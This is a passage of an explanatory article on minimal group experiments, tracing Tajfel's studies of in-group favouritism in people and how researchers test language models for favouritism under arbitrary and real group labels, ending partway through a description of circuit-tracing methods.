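# Minimal group experiments on language models: arbitrary labels versus real identities

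## The minimal group experiment in people and how it is put to a language model

The minimal group paradigm is a social psychology experiment in which researchers sort participants into meaningless groups and measure whether they favour their own. Henri Tajfel, a social psychologist at the University of Bristol, and his colleagues published the first results in 1970 and 1971, and psychologists have varied the design since. Participants usually show in-group favouritism, which means they treat or rate members of the group they were told they belong to (the in-group) better than members of any other group (an out-group).

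More recently, researchers have run versions of the experiment on large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which learn from human writing. Some researchers tell a model that it belongs to Blue and not to Green. These are arbitrary labels, which the experimenter assigns at random and which carry no information about a group's members. Others use a real identity label, the name of a group that exists outside the experiment and that people write about, such as a party, a nationality, "AI" or a family of models. A model that favors Blue has presumably learned something general about groups from human text, while one that favors only groups it has read about may have learned just opinions on those groups.

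### Paintings, dots and booklets

Most earlier theories attributed hostility between groups to their history with each other, such as competition for resources or established stereotypes. In Muzafer Sherif's summer-camp study of the 1950s, boys of similar background turned against each other after researchers split them into two teams and ran several days of team-building and rivalry. *Moderators of Intergroup Discrimination in the Minimal Group Paradigm* (Pechar and Kranton, 2017) treats this study as a forerunner of the minimal group experiment, in which Tajfel removed both the team-building and the rivalry.

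His participants were schoolboys of 14 and 15. In one version they gave their preferences among paintings by Paul Klee and Wassily Kandinsky, and in another they guessed how many dots had appeared on a screen. The experimenters then told each boy in private which group he was in and that his answers had determined it. Sánchez-Zavala, Corral Frías and Lucas explain in *Minimal Group Effect* that the assignment was actually random, and that no boy knew which group any of his schoolmates was in.

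Each boy then worked alone through a booklet, awarding money to pairs of other boys. Tajfel and Turner (1979), in *An Integrative Theory of Intergroup Conflict*, stress that he knew only each recipient's code number and group, such as number 51 of the X group, and was never one of the two himself. The groups had never met as groups and had nothing to quarrel over, and favouring his own group brought him no obvious financial return. Boys who like the same painter do have something in common, which could have explained the favouritism. A follow-up in 1973 ruled this out by telling participants openly that the assignment was random, and they still favoured their own group.

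### A matrix worked through

Each page of the booklet offered a row of fixed pairs of payments, chosen so that participants with different aims would pick different pairs. A participant might want to maximize the total paid to the two recipients (maximum joint profit), the amount paid to the in-group member (maximum in-group profit), or the in-group member's lead over the other recipient (maximum difference).

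*Identifying Dominant Allocation Strategies of Individuals in the Minimal Group Paradigm* (Blank, 2003) reproduces a well-known matrix of thirteen columns, from which the participant picks one. One recipient's payment rises from 7 to 19 in steps of 1, and the other's rises from 1 to 25 in steps of 2. When the in-group member has the 7-to-19 row, this matrix alone cannot separate in-group profit from joint profit, because both peak in the last column. Reversing that row, so that it runs from 19 down to 7, separates them by moving the peak of in-group profit to the first column.

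| In-group row | Column | In-group member | Out-group member | Joint total | In-group lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | 1 | 7 | 1 | 8 | +6 |
| Rising | 2 | 8 | 3 | 11 | +5 |
| Rising | 7 | 13 | 13 | 26 | 0 |
| Rising | 13 | 19 | 25 | 44 | −6 |
| Falling | 1 | 19 | 1 | 20 | +18 |
| Falling | 7 | 13 | 13 | 26 | 0 |
| Falling | 13 | 7 | 25 | 32 | −18 |

Someone who wants the largest total picks column 13 both times. Someone who wants the most for the in-group member picks column 13 when that member's row rises and column 1 when it falls, which gives him 19 either way. Only someone who cares about the in-group member being ahead picks column 1 both times, even though in the rising version this gives him 7 when he could have had 19. Column 7 is an even split.

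Tajfel and Turner report that maximum difference between the groups mattered more to participants than maximum in-group profit, though fairness was also influential. Lumen Learning's psychology textbook gives the example of a boy who awards 8 points to his own group and 3 to the other, which is column 2 of the rising version, although he could have given each group 13 on the same page.

They also report that, on pages where both recipients belonged to the same group, participants came closer to the largest joint payment for two in-group members than for two out-group members. They gave out-group pairs less even though the in-group would have lost nothing if they had given more. The experiment had no recipients without a group to serve as a neutral baseline, so this comparison with in-group pairs can't establish out-group derogation, which means treating the out-group worse than such a baseline.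 Some of the work on models also lacks this baseline.

Psychologists use pull scores to measure the strength of a participant's aims. They present the rising matrix twice, swapping which row belongs to the in-group. All the aims agree in one version, but maximum difference conflicts with joint and in-group profit in the other. In Blank's worked example, a participant scores 10 out of 12 on joint and in-group profit when the aims agree and 3 when they conflict. Subtracting 3 from 10 gives the pull of maximum difference, which is 7. The pull of joint and in-group profit against maximum difference is only 1.

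A weak average on these scores can come from a minority who discriminate a lot and a large group who hardly do so at all. Blank ran a standard minimal group experiment with 32 people and classified each by the aim that dominated their choices, splitting ties. Fairness dominated for 15.5 of them, maximum difference in favour of the in-group for 7, and keeping the joint total low for 6.5. The average pull of maximum difference was 0.67 on a scale that runs to 12, and it did not differ reliably from zero. Blank acknowledges that the scoring also makes a person who picks columns at random look fair.

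### How large the effect is in people

Balliet, Wu and De Dreu (2014), in *In-group favoritism in cooperation*, pooled experiments in which people could give something up to benefit someone else. People cooperated more with in-group members, by about a third of a standard deviation (d = 0.32). The gap was smaller (0.19) when players' outcomes did not depend on one another, as in a dictator game, where one player divides a sum and the other must accept the split. It was larger (0.42) in social dilemmas, where each player's result depends on what the others do. Balliet, Wu and De Dreu attribute the gap to favouring the in-group rather than derogating the out-group.

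The figure of 0.19 is the closest match to Tajfel's setup, but it doesn't measure the same thing. The pooled studies include natural groups as well as laboratory ones, and their participants gave up something of their own when they gave to others, whereas Tajfel's boys handed out the experimenters' money.

Pechar and Kranton included only studies with the pure design, 84 of them from 64 articles, in which people allocated money, points or goods and did not play a strategic game. To find which changes to the experiment increase discrimination, they coded each study 1 if the change increased it, 0 if it did not and 0.5 if the evidence was mixed, then averaged the codes. The averages measure how often a change increased discrimination but not by how much, and the review has no pooled effect size. Making people more conscious of their group, or more attached to it, scored 0.80 over 15 studies.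 Priming a social norm scored 0.63, with talk of loyalty or competition raising discrimination and talk of equality lowering it. Status differences between the groups scored 0.47, which means the studies disagreed.

Some smaller findings are relevant to designing a test for a model. Two studies in their review used three groups and found no significant in-group bias. Buhl (1999), another meta-analysis, found more favouritism when participants shared out good things than bad ones, but some in both cases. Most participants in this literature were Western students, though Sánchez-Zavala and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Rahal and Schulze Spüntrup that found varying amounts of in-group favouritism in all 20 countries it covered.

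It is harder to tell from these studies how much a real identity adds to an arbitrary one. Pechar and Kranton's selection of studies excludes natural groups. One study in it found more discrimination when the group seemed to be based on a shared preference than when it was plainly random, and another found more when people chose their own group. But Pinter and Greenwald compared several ways of forming groups and found that all of them worked equally well when the measure was how people allocated resources.

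Comparing minimal and real groups directly requires testing the same people with both. The Psychological Science Accelerator's *PSA008* is a plan to do this, comparing minimal group bias with bias towards a first cousin and towards a fellow national. *Large-scale cross-societal examination of real- and minimal-group biases*, from the same project, predicts that the minimal group effect will be stronger where people trust strangers and institutions more, but does not extend that prediction to real groups. The project's psychologists evidently think the two biases may have different sources, even in humans.

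### Two explanations

Tajfel and Turner's explanation, which became known as social identity theory, assumes that people want to think well of themselves and that part of their self-image comes from the groups they belong to. A group looks good or bad only by comparison with another group. In the laboratory, the X group has no history or achievements, so it can be compared with the other group only on money. A participant who wants X to look good therefore has to give it more money than the other group. This explains why participants would accept less money for their own group to keep it ahead.

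An experiment by Turner and Brown provides supporting evidence. Children decided how to share payments between their own group and others, and they discriminated more against a group whose performance was a natural comparison for their own than against one whose performance was not. Financial self-interest would not explain this difference. In another of Turner's experiments, participants divided rewards between themselves and one other person, and took relatively less for themselves when that person belonged to their minimal group.

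The rival account explains favouritism as reciprocity limited to the group. A boy cannot pay himself, but he is a recipient in every other boy's booklet. If he expects boys in his group to look after one another, favouring them is his side of the bargain. Pechar and Kranton cite an experiment by Yamagishi and Mifune that fits this account well. Bias appeared when giver and recipient each knew the other's group and disappeared when only the giver knew. The larger effect that Balliet and colleagues found in interdependent games also fits.

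Gagnon and Bourhis (1996), in *Discrimination in the Minimal Group Paradigm*, tested the social identity and reciprocity accounts against each other with 94 undergraduates. Participants whose own outcome did not depend on their group discriminated as much as those whose outcome did, which is evidence against reciprocity. Durrheim, Quayle and colleagues (2016), in *Investigating the Evolution of Ingroup Favoritism Using a Minimal Group Interaction Paradigm*, still describe the research as an attempt to decide between categorisation and expected reciprocation. The boy who cuts his own group's payment from 13 to 8 is hard to explain by reciprocity, since nobody in the group is better off, but social identity does not easily explain why it should matter what the recipient knows.

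Gerard and Hoyt suggest that participants simply did what they thought the experimenter wanted. Tajfel and Turner answer that participants' reports after the sessions showed no shared idea of the proper way to behave, and that the few who guessed the hypothesis did not always act on it. They add that even if a mere hint of "groups" is enough to set off competition, someone still has to explain why it doesn't lead to an even split or a joint effort to get the most money from the experimenters.

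Dunham (2018), in *Mere Membership*, draws the stronger conclusion that humans are probably predisposed to favour their own group from early in life. Rich social learning cannot be the cause, Dunham argues, because nobody can have learned anything about a group that did not exist ten minutes ago. This inference fails for a language model, which has no evolved disposition, so if it favours Blue, it does so because of its training.

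### From booklet to prompt

To run the experiment on a model, a researcher writes it out as text. The label usually goes in the system prompt, a block of standing instructions that comes before the conversation, or in the opening lines of the question. A sentence such as "You are a member of the Blue group" replaces the paintings used with people. The researcher can keep the pretext by asking the model for a preference before announcing its group, but this is optional.

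The recipients may exist only in the text, as participant 51 did in the booklet. They may also be other copies of the model, each with its own label, whose answers are added to what the first copy reads next. Or the recipient may be the supposed author of an opinion, and the researcher looks at how the model responds to that opinion.

Experiments on language models measure a wider range of outcomes than Tajfel's did. Dividing points is theligature closest to his task. Trust can be measured as a rating, or as the share of a stake that the model would hand to a stranger who might not return it. Ratings can cover warmth, competence, or how positive the model's sentences about a group are. Agreement is how readily the model adopts an answer when the person offering it shares its label. The human studies give good reason not to treat these measures as one quantity, since the size of the effect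 changed with what participants were handing out and whether they depended on each other. A model's bias in ratings should therefore not be compared directly with a d of 0.32 for cooperation.

Experiments on models need some controls that experiments on people mostly do not. A model may favour the word "Blue", or whichever recipient is listed first, so a careful researcher swaps the names and the order to check that the favouritism follows the shared label. The researcher also repeats the prompt many times, because the output varies from run to run. A thousand runs of one model are closer to one participant answering a thousand times than to a thousand participants, so even a tiny p-value gives little reason to expect the same result from a different model. Blank's warning about random choices also applies to models, because one that cannot follow the matrix and picks columns haphazardly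 will look even-handed.

Several features of the human experiment are lost when the subject is a language model. The model can't buy anything with the points. In the plain version, no other participant allocates points to the model, so it has no return favour to expect, and it is at best unclear whether a model has any self-esteem that a winning group could raise. Either human motive could still affect the model's choices, because people who had those motives wrote the training text, but the model would then be imitating the motive's effects. Group membership also doesn't last for an ordinary model, which is Blue for the length of a prompt and begins the next conversation without the label, whereas a Bristol schoolboy remembered afterwards which group he had been in. And since Tajfel's experiments are standard material in introductory textbooks, a model has very probably been trained on descriptions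 of the result before it is tested.

The kind of model tested also matters. A base model has learned only to predict how a text continues, so the researcher has to phrase the task as an unfinished passage for the model to complete. Developers make a post-trained model by training a base model further to follow instructions and meet standards of behaviour, which generally include treating people fairly. A post-trained model can answer the booklet's question directly, but an even split from it is hard to interpret. Reminding people about equality is enough to lower discrimination between minimal groups, and post-training gives a model something like that reminder before the experiment begins.

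## What favouritism under arbitrary and real labels would each show

Suppose a researcher tells a model that it is a Democrat, and the model then rates a Democrat above a Republican. It may be favouring its own side. It may rate Democrats higher regardless, and would have given the same ratings if the researcher had called it a Republican. Or it may be writing what a Democrat would be likely to write. To tell these explanations apart, the researcher has to vary both the model's assigned group and the group it rates, then repeat the task with meaningless labels.

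### A rule, an attitude and an imitation

A group schema is a general rule, "favour those who share my label", that a model could apply to any label. A model with such a rule should favour Kappas when it is a Kappa just as it favours Democrats when it is a Democrat, and swapping the names of the groups should make no difference. Lee (2026) takes a similar view in *Human-like in-group bias in instruction-tuned language model agents*. Lee placed model agents in two invented groups, Kappa and Tilon, and traces their favouritism to training text full of stories about solidarity within groups, threats from outside and coalitions. A model trained on thousands of such stories about different groups could learn what they have in common and apply it to Kappas, even if its training text never mentioned them.

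Tajfel first explained the human result in a similar way, though he later abandoned that explanation. *I know you expect me to favor my ingroup* (2018) revives this "generic norm" hypothesis, which holds that people believe most groups want their members to favour the group, and apply that belief to a group they have just joined. This hypothesis is easier to apply to a language model than one based on an inborn predisposition, because a model could learn a norm from text.

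A learned association is a positive or negative attitude tied to one particular group. Lee cites a 2017 finding by Caliskan and colleagues that word embeddings, the lists of numbers that programs use to represent words, reproduce human biases such as links between genders and occupations. A model with such an association can favour a group without being assigned to one. If it has learned a more positive association with Democrats than with Republicans, it should rate Democrats higher whichever party the researcher assigns it to. It should have no such association with arbitrary labels like Kappas and Tilons.

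A model given a real label can also imitate the people it describes. Republicans write a great deal about Democrats, and a model told that it is a Republican may reproduce what they typically write. Its ratings would then change with its assigned group, as they would under a schema, but they would follow that group's known opinions. If the group is known for self-criticism, a model assigned to it might rate it poorly. With an arbitrary label such as Kappa, the model has no such writing to imitate, because no one has written as a Kappa.

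Asking for the ratings without assigning the model a group is one way to separate an association from imitation. The model then has no group member to imitate, but its general attitude should remain.

### Crossing the groups

In a crossed design, the researcher assigns the model to each group in turn and has it rate members of every group. Let S(i,j) be the score that a model assigned to group i gives a member of group j. The score can be written as a sum:

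S(i,j) = m + a_i + v_j + s·[i=j] + r_ij

Here m is the general level of the scores. The term a_i is how much the model's scores for all recipients rise or fall when it belongs to group i, and v_j is how much its scores for group j rise or fall, whichever group the model belongs to. The bracket [i=j] equals 1 when the two groups are the same and 0 when they differ, so s is the same-label bonus that a recipient gets for sharing the model's label. The term r_ij covers anything else specific to the pair. By convention, the a terms add up to zero across the groups, and so do the v terms.

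Psychologists already use most of this formula for individuals, in the social relations model. *Maximum likelihood estimation of a social relations structural equation model* explains it with ratings of liking. How much one person likes another is the sum of an overall average, how much the first person likes people in general, how much people in general like the second, and the first person's particular liking for the second. In these studies people rate each other but not themselves, so the diagonal of the table is blank, as in the sample data in *Estimating the reliability of round‐robin judgments with social relations confirmatory factor analyses*. With groups the diagonal is filled in, because a Democrat can rate another Democrat, and we estimate the bonus s by comparing the diagonal with the rest of the table.

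A schema predicts that s is positive for any set of labels. A learned association predicts that the v terms differ and s is zero. Imitation is harder to identify because it can affect different terms. Imitating an opinion that one group is known to hold about another changes r_ij. But if most groups are known to speak well of themselves, imitating them raises all the diagonal entries, where each group rates itself, exactly as a same-label bonus (s) would.

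*Language Models Predict Empathy Gaps Between Social In-groups and Out-groups* (Hou, Daumé and Rudinger, 2025) filled in a table of this form for nationalities. The lowest score came from a model playing a Palestinian and judging an Israeli's emotions. Part of this is a low a_i, since the Palestinian persona gave low scores overall, and the rest looks like r_ij.

### A worked example

The numbers below are invented. D and R are two real parties, Blue and Green are arbitrary groups, and the model rates members of each from 0 to 100.

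| Labels | Model's group | Rating of own group | Rating of other group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | D | 70 | 40 | 30 |
| Real | R | 65 | 55 | 10 |
| Arbitrary | Blue | 60 | 50 | 10 |
| Arbitrary | Green | 60 | 50 | 10 |

For the parties, the same-label bonus is the average of the two gaps, which is 20. Averaged over both assignments, D's rating is 62.5 (from 70 and 55) and R's is 52.5 (from 40 and 65), so the attitude gap is 10 points in favour of D, separate from any effect of the model's own party. This raises the same-label gap to 30 when the model is a D and lowers it to 10 when it is an R. The model also gives slightly higher ratings overall as an R, averaging 60 against 55 as a D. For the arbitrary groups, the bonus is 10 and the attitude gap is zero.

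A researcher who only assigned the model to D would report 30 points of favouritism, when the true bonus is 20. The researcher could even report a bonus for a model that has none. Suppose a different model rates D at 60 and R at 50 whatever its own party. Testing it only as a D would show 10 points of apparent favouritism, but the crossed table would show gaps of +10 and −10, which average to zero.

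The crossed design has a limitation when the labels are real. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) compared arbitrary labels with real ones such as "AI" and "human", and always gave models their true identity in the real conditions to avoid role-play. This is sensible, but it means that no model was ever labelled human. Any difference between how a model treats AI systems and how it treats people is then the own-group bonus plus the difference between its attitudes to the two, and the data cannot separate them. Separating them would require telling the model that it is human, which brings back the role-play. Arbitrary labels don't have this problem, because a model can be called Blue or Green without contradicting any fact about it. Soffer and colleagues swapped the two colours and reproduced their results to within 1%.

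The bonus also doesn't separate in-group favouritism from out-group derogation. Separating them requires a baseline rating for recipients with no group. If the model in the table rates such a person at 50, it is raising its own group by 10 points. If it rates them at 60, the whole bonus is out-group derogation.

### Why two groups are not enough

Two groups give only four scores, one for each combination of assigned group and recipient group. The general level, the difference in generosity between the two assignments, the difference in attitude towards the two recipients and the same-label bonus can together fit any four scores exactly, so r_ij cannot be estimated separately.

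Caticha, Sant'Ana and colleagues (2026) make the same point about a simulated population with two arbitrary classes in *Emergent Discrimination and Polarization in Multi-Agent Systems*. They note that any pattern of bias between a sender and a receiver splits in exactly one way into four parts: a uniform part, a part that depends on the receiver's class, a part that depends on the sender's class, and a part that depends on whether the classes match. Only the matching part varies with class but stays the same when the two class names are exchanged. Swapping Blue and Green is therefore a useful check, because averaging over the swap cancels any preference for a colour and keeps the bonus for a shared class.

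With real parties, though, the matching part (20 points in the example) could come from a rule the model would apply to any label, or from hostility between these two parties in particular. Either one makes own-party ratings higher than cross-party ratings.

Adding a third party helps distinguish a general schema from a learned feud. A model with only the schema would rate its own party at 70 and every other party at 50. A model with no schema that has learned a feud between D and R would rate each at 50 when assigned to the other, and give 70 in every other case. A study of D and R alone would get the same four ratings from both models. If the researcher adds Libertarians, a model assigned to D rates them at 50 if it has the schema and at 70 if it has learned only the feud. The researcher has to compare the individual pairs rather than rely on the average bonus, because even with only the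 feud, own-party ratings average almost 7 points higher than the rest.

The check gets stronger as groups are added. With k groups, there are k² scores and 2k quantities to estimate before r_ij, which leaves k(k−2) independent comparisons for the pairs. There are none with two groups, three with three groups, and 399 with the 21 nationalities that Hou and colleagues used.

Arbitrary labels mostly avoid the difficulty even with two groups. In the formula, v_j and r_ij should be zero for the groups that Tajfel described in *Experiments in Intergroup Discrimination* (1970). Kappa and Tilon have no history of conflict that a model could have learned, so a bonus that remains after their names are swapped is at least not a bonus for particular groups.

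### The four possible outcomes

Suppose a researcher runs the crossed design with both kinds of label, on the same task and the same scale.

If the model shows a same-label bonus under both kinds of label, the result fits a schema. In the example, the bonus is 10 points for colours and 20 for parties, but subtracting one from the other doesn't show where the extra 10 points come from. They could reflect a feud between the parties or an imitation of partisans, or the schema itself could have a stronger effect because a party is a more vivid group than a colour. That last possibility would match findings in people, where stronger attachment to a group increased discrimination in most of the studies that Pechar and Kranton reviewed.

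Lee expects real labels to produce larger effects than the invented labels Kappa and Tilon, because models have learned stronger expectations about real groups. Lee therefore regards the results for invented labels as a likely lower bound. This may be right for groups the model already tends to favour, but not necessarily for others, because learned attitudes can also favour the opposing group. In the example, a model assigned to R shows a gap of 10, the same as for an arbitrary colour. If the general preference for D were 25 points instead of 10, the model would rate D 5 points higher than its own party.

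Favouritism that appears only under real labels is evidence against a general schema and for something specific to the groups. The crossed table can help identify what that is. Differences confined to the v terms suggest learned associations. A raised diagonal suggests imitation, feuds between particular pairs of groups, or a narrower schema that the model applies only to labels it recognises as real groups. Obscure real groups, such as the residents of small towns that people have written very little about, could test for the narrower schema. It should still produce a bonus for them, while imitation would have little text to draw on.

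It would seem odd for a model to favour its own group only when the labels are arbitrary, because people generally care more about their country than about a coloured team. Learned associations cannot explain this pattern, but post-training might. Developers have good reason to teach a model to be even-handed about parties and nationalities, and no particular reason to teach it to be fair to an arbitrary group such as Tilons. Soffer and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for why their models discounted an arbitrary out-group but not a human one, which is that training that rewards deference to people may have overridden the effect in the human case. A less interesting explanation is that the model is reciting the known result. The textbook version of the minimal group experiment uses meaningless groups, so a model reciting it would show favouritism with Blue and Green but not with Democrats.

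When neither kind of label produces a bonus, the simplest interpretation is that the model has no schema and isn't imitating partisans. It may still have learned associations, which appear in the v terms and can exist without a bonus. A researcher who reports only the average difference between own-group and other-group ratings across all assignments would miss them.

### How far a result with arbitrary labels can be trusted

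Favouritism between Kappa and Tilon can't be explained by attitudes to known groups, but it does not establish a schema as a standing tendency of the model. The prompt gives the model little to go on except the labels, so the model may treat its own label as an instruction about which part to play. Chen (2026) argues in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* that a free division of points encourages this role-playing, and found that most of the label effect disappeared once the model could keep points for itself.

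Role-play of this kind still requires the model to have learned that group members favour each other. It does not show whether the model would act on that knowledge when no one has cast it as a group member and something else is at stake. The difference between knowing and acting matters a great deal for predicting how a model will behave when it has work to do, though it may not matter much for studying what models absorbed from human text.

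Favouritism can also come from copying. If the prompt includes a record of earlier rounds in which Kappas give to Kappas, the model may simply continue the pattern. Chen found that favouritism reversed when the record showed the model's group favouring the other side. To isolate the label's effect, the researcher has to test the model with no record or with one in which everyone divides evenly.

An even simpler explanation is that the model might lean towards a word its prompt has already used, since "Kappa" appears in the model's own description and again beside one of the recipients. Swapping the names would not detect this, because the repeated word changes along with the label. A researcher could check by mentioning Kappa in the same place without making the model a member, for example as the name of the room. If the model still gives more to Kappas, the bonus does not depend on membership.

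A null result is no easier to interpret. Lee warns that the large commercial models, which go through more alignment training than the smaller ones in that study, may suppress or redirect this kind of favouritism. *I know you expect me to favor my ingroup* proposes that, among humans, norms against discrimination originally come from bodies outside the groups, such as the United Nations, that act as moral referees. A model's developer is in a similar position, and the model could have learned both that groups favour their own members and that it should not do the same.

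Refusals can also produce an apparent null result. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) reports that gpt-oss-120B, an OpenAI model, declined about 24% of the allocations in one condition of a minimal group task. If a researcher counted refusals at that rate as even splits, a true bonus of 10 points would be measured as 7.6. Excluding refusals could also understate favouritism if the model tends to refuse in the cases where it would otherwise have discriminated.

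Still, if defenders of the schema could attribute every null result to suppression, no experiment would ever count against the schema, so suppression needs its own evidence. The most direct evidence would be a base model that favours its label and a post-trained version of the same model that does not. This comparison is hard to make, and Lee left base models out because they could not reliably answer in the format the simulation required.

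Favouritism that returns when the circumstances change is weaker evidence. Chen found no label effect in OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, but the model favoured its own group by more than 5 points out of 10 after reading a scripted history in which each group favoured itself. Finding no effect from the label alone therefore did not mean that Astra would always treat the groups alike. But the favouritism after the script doesn't reveal a hidden schema, because the model also favoured the other group when the script showed its own group favouring the other.

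## "We" and "they" with no group named

A base model often can't fill in a table of payments, but it can finish a sentence. In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024) used sentence completion to test 77 language models, some base and some post-trained. They gave each model the words "We are" or "They are" and measured how positive or negative the rest of the sentence was. The prompt names no group, real or arbitrary, so the model has to fill in who "we" and "they" are. The pronoun alone might be enough to make a model with a group schema favour its own side.

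### How the completions are scored

The researchers collected 1,000 sentences of each kind from every model. For base models, the two words were the whole prompt. This didn't work for chat models. GPT-4 typically replied that the message seemed incomplete, and when the researchers asked chat models to finish the sentence, they mostly got the same few lines about being ready for any challenge. To get more varied answers, they put a random sentence from C4, a large collection of web text, before the request. They also discarded very short and repetitive sentences, which generally made up 40% to 70% of the raw output.

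A classifier then sorted the sentences into positive, neutral and negative. It is a version of RoBERTa, an older and smaller language model, with extra training on tweets. Ten other sentiment measures gave broadly similar results.

Hu and colleagues reduce the counts to two odds ratios. In-group solidarity is the odds that a "We are" sentence is positive, divided by the same odds for a "They are" sentence. Out-group hostility is the odds that a "They are" sentence is negative, divided by the same odds for a "We are" sentence. A ratio of 1 means no difference. They use a regression to adjust both ratios for sentence length and vocabulary variety. Hu and colleagues describe a solidarity of 1.93 as "We are" sentences being "93% more likely" to be positive, which is easy to misread because odds are not probabilities. If 30% of a model's "They are" sentences were positive, a ratio of 1.93 would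 put the "We are" sentences at about 45%, or one and a half times as many.

| Who wrote the sentences | In-group solidarity | Out-group hostility |
|---|---|---|
| 56 models, bare two-word prompt | 1.93 | 2.15 |
| People, in four collections of web text | 1.68 | 1.70 |
| Models, in real chats | 1.80 | 1.57 |
| Users, in real chats | 1.86 | 2.58 |
| 12 small models, before training on partisan tweets | 1.86 | 1.83 |
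| The same 12 models, after it | 4.61 | 6.50 |

Of the 56 models that could answer the bare prompt, 52 showed solidarity and 50 showed hostility. An earlier preprint of the study (Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues, 2023) gives ratios for individual models. GPT-2 with 124 million parameters scored 2.53 on solidarity and 2.34 on hostility, and the much larger Mixtral scored 2.15 and 3.76. Google's text-bison scored 0.96 and 1.03, showing neither. In model families with several sizes, larger models showed very slightly more hostility and no more solidarity.

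Hostility here has no neutral baseline, so it is not out-group derogation in the strict sense. Both ratios would go up if a model turned some of its negative "We are" sentences into positive ones and left its "They are" sentences unchanged.

The human figures come from sentences beginning "We are" or "They are" in the kind of web text that developers train models on. Hu and colleagues found that 44 models were statistically indistinguishable from the human average on solidarity and 42 on hostility. The hostility count is weaker evidence of similarity to people because, according to the preprint's supplement, it includes all six models that showed no significant hostility. With 1,000 sentences of each kind and a strict threshold for significance, a model's hostility could be statistically indistinguishable from both the human average and zero.

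The chat figures come from 25,395 sentences in WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, two public collections of conversations with chatbots. Users were clearly more hostile than the models. People often ask chatbots to write on somebody else's behalf, so it is hard to tell whose group a model's "we" refers to. For example, a cheerful "We are" in a company announcement shows little about the model's attitude to its own group, if it has one.

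### Base and post-trained versions

Hu and colleagues compared base models with their post-trained versions in several model families, which is the most direct check of whether post-training suppresses the bias. Models further trained to follow instructions showed less hostility than their base versions but no less solidarity. Models also trained on human preferences between answers showed less of both.

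The preference-tuned models also got a different prompt, with the random web sentence in front. For the few models that could answer both prompts, the change had no consistent effect. It lowered both ratios for J2-Jumbo-Instruct and raised both for text-bison. Some of the drop in chat models may therefore come from the prompt.

The result also depends on the measure. *Probing Social Identity Bias in Chinese LLMs with Gendered Pronouns* (2026) found the same asymmetry between "we" and "they" in Chinese. Instruction tuning often narrowed the gap in sentiment, but the gap in toxicity was more persistent. Post-training seems to make models politer about "them" without removing the asymmetry. The study's 2025 preprint adds that the biases persist, and may intensify, in real conversations.

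### Training on partisan tweets

Hu and colleagues wanted to find out where the gap comes from. Training models from scratch on text without group bias would have cost too much, so they fine-tuned twelve existing models on tweets by US Republicans or Democrats. The models came from the GPT-2, BLOOM and BLOOMZ families, and none was larger than 3 billion parameters. They then repeated the bare prompts, which mention no party.

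Both ratios rose in every model. The pooled hostility ratio went from 1.83 to 6.50, which the researchers describe as roughly five times more hostility toward a general out-group. That multiple depends on how it is calculated, since the odds ratio itself grew about 3.6 times and its excess over 1 grew about 6.6 times. The solidarity ratio rose from 1.86 to 4.61 even though "We are" sentences were positive less often after the extra training, because positive "They are" sentences became rarer still.

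*Large language models act as if they are part of a group* (Savcisens, 2025), a commentary on the study, attributes the models' prejudices to biased training text. The partisan experiment supports this, because the researchers changed only the text.

The completions suggest that the models' hostility to an unnamed "they" was directed at the particular opponents attacked in the tweets, rather than at out-groups in general. After Republican training, the smallest GPT-2 produced the sentence "They are the evil Democrats who have failed America." A Republican tweeting about "them" often means Democrats, and the model had learned to fill in the pronoun the same way. The researchers got similar results with other openings, such as "They typically" and "Their way is", but these also leave open who "they" are.

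A test of transfer would first have to check whether partisan training also makes a model harsher about a rival choir, or about Tilons when the model has been labelled a Kappa. If it did, the hostility would have spread beyond the parties.

Another experiment bears indirectly on transfer. Hu and colleagues searched the tweets for positive sentences with "we" words and negative sentences with "they" words, then retrained the smallest GPT-2 without half or all of them. Removing half had little effect. Removing all the sentences of one kind reduced the gap further, and removing both kinds brought it to about the level of the original GPT-2 or below, with solidarity close to 1.

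The remaining tweets were still partisan, and many presumably criticised the other party by name. If training on criticism of named opponents made a model more hostile to "them" in general, those tweets should have kept the gap above its starting point, but they didn't. This is weak evidence against transfer. The filter also biased the data, because a model trained on no positive sentences containing "we" will learn to avoid writing them. That alone would lower solidarity and could have hidden some transfer.

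### The same test on newer models

No model in this study is newer than early 2024. Prama, Zimmerman and colleagues (2025), in *Us-vs-Them bias in Large Language Models*, repeated the sentence completions with GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-3.1, Grok-3.0, Gemma-2.0 and Llama-3.1. They had GPT-4.1 rate each sentence from 0 to 100 for how strongly it favoured the in-group or disparaged the out-group. GPT-4.1's own "We are" sentences averaged 84.8 and its "They are" sentences 45.2. At the other end of the range, Llama-3.1's averaged 53.1 and 63.6.

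These scores are difficult to use because GPT-4.1 rated its own sentences as well as those of other models, and its ratings differed from those of human raters by 12.6 points on average, more than several of the differences between models. "They are" sentences also scored lower on happiness, by 0.47 points on a nine-point scale, in a word count that did not depend on GPT-4.1. So the direction of the effect probably holds for these newer models, but its size is uncertain.

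Prama and colleagues also tested OLMoE, a small open model, which scored only 20.0 and 12.7. They attribute the low scores to its training data, which contained no social media posts. This explanation fits the partisan tweet experiment, but OLMoE also differs from the other models in size and design, and its training data included a general web corpus.

### Tracing the gap inside a model

A gap in the output could come from a few connections inside the model or from nearly all of them. In *Localized, unstable, and entangled*, Prama, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026) looked for the source of the gap in GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 Large, Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B. All four are small base models released between 2019 and 2024, so the findings may not carry over to the far larger post-trained models in use in 2026.

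Unlike the bare completions, the 660 prompts first give the model an identity, as in "Consider yourself liberals. We are so". The researchers put each of 165 identities, including Buddhists, nurses, Yankees fans and smokers, into four sentence patterns. They scored only the next word, using LabMT, a list that rates 10,219 English words for happiness from 1 to 9. From the model's most likely next words, they added up the probabilities of the happy ones (above 6) and subtracted those of the unhappy ones (below 4). The average over all prompts is the sentiment score, L.

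Their method, edge attribution patching, compares each prompt with an altered copy. One type of copy replaces the identity with a meaningless string, as in "Consider yourself abc. We are so". The other keeps the identity but swaps the pronoun, as in "Consider yourself liberals. They are so".

A model of this type is a stack of layers, and each layer has components that pass their output on to components further up. Each of these connections is an edge. GPT-2 Small has 32,491 edges on this count, and the two Llama models have 542,257 each. The researchers first run the original prompt and record every component's output, then do the same with the altered prompt. To find out how much one edge matters, they could run the original prompt again while that edge alone carries its signal from the altered one, and see how far L moves. Doing this half a million times would take too long, so they estimate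 the result:

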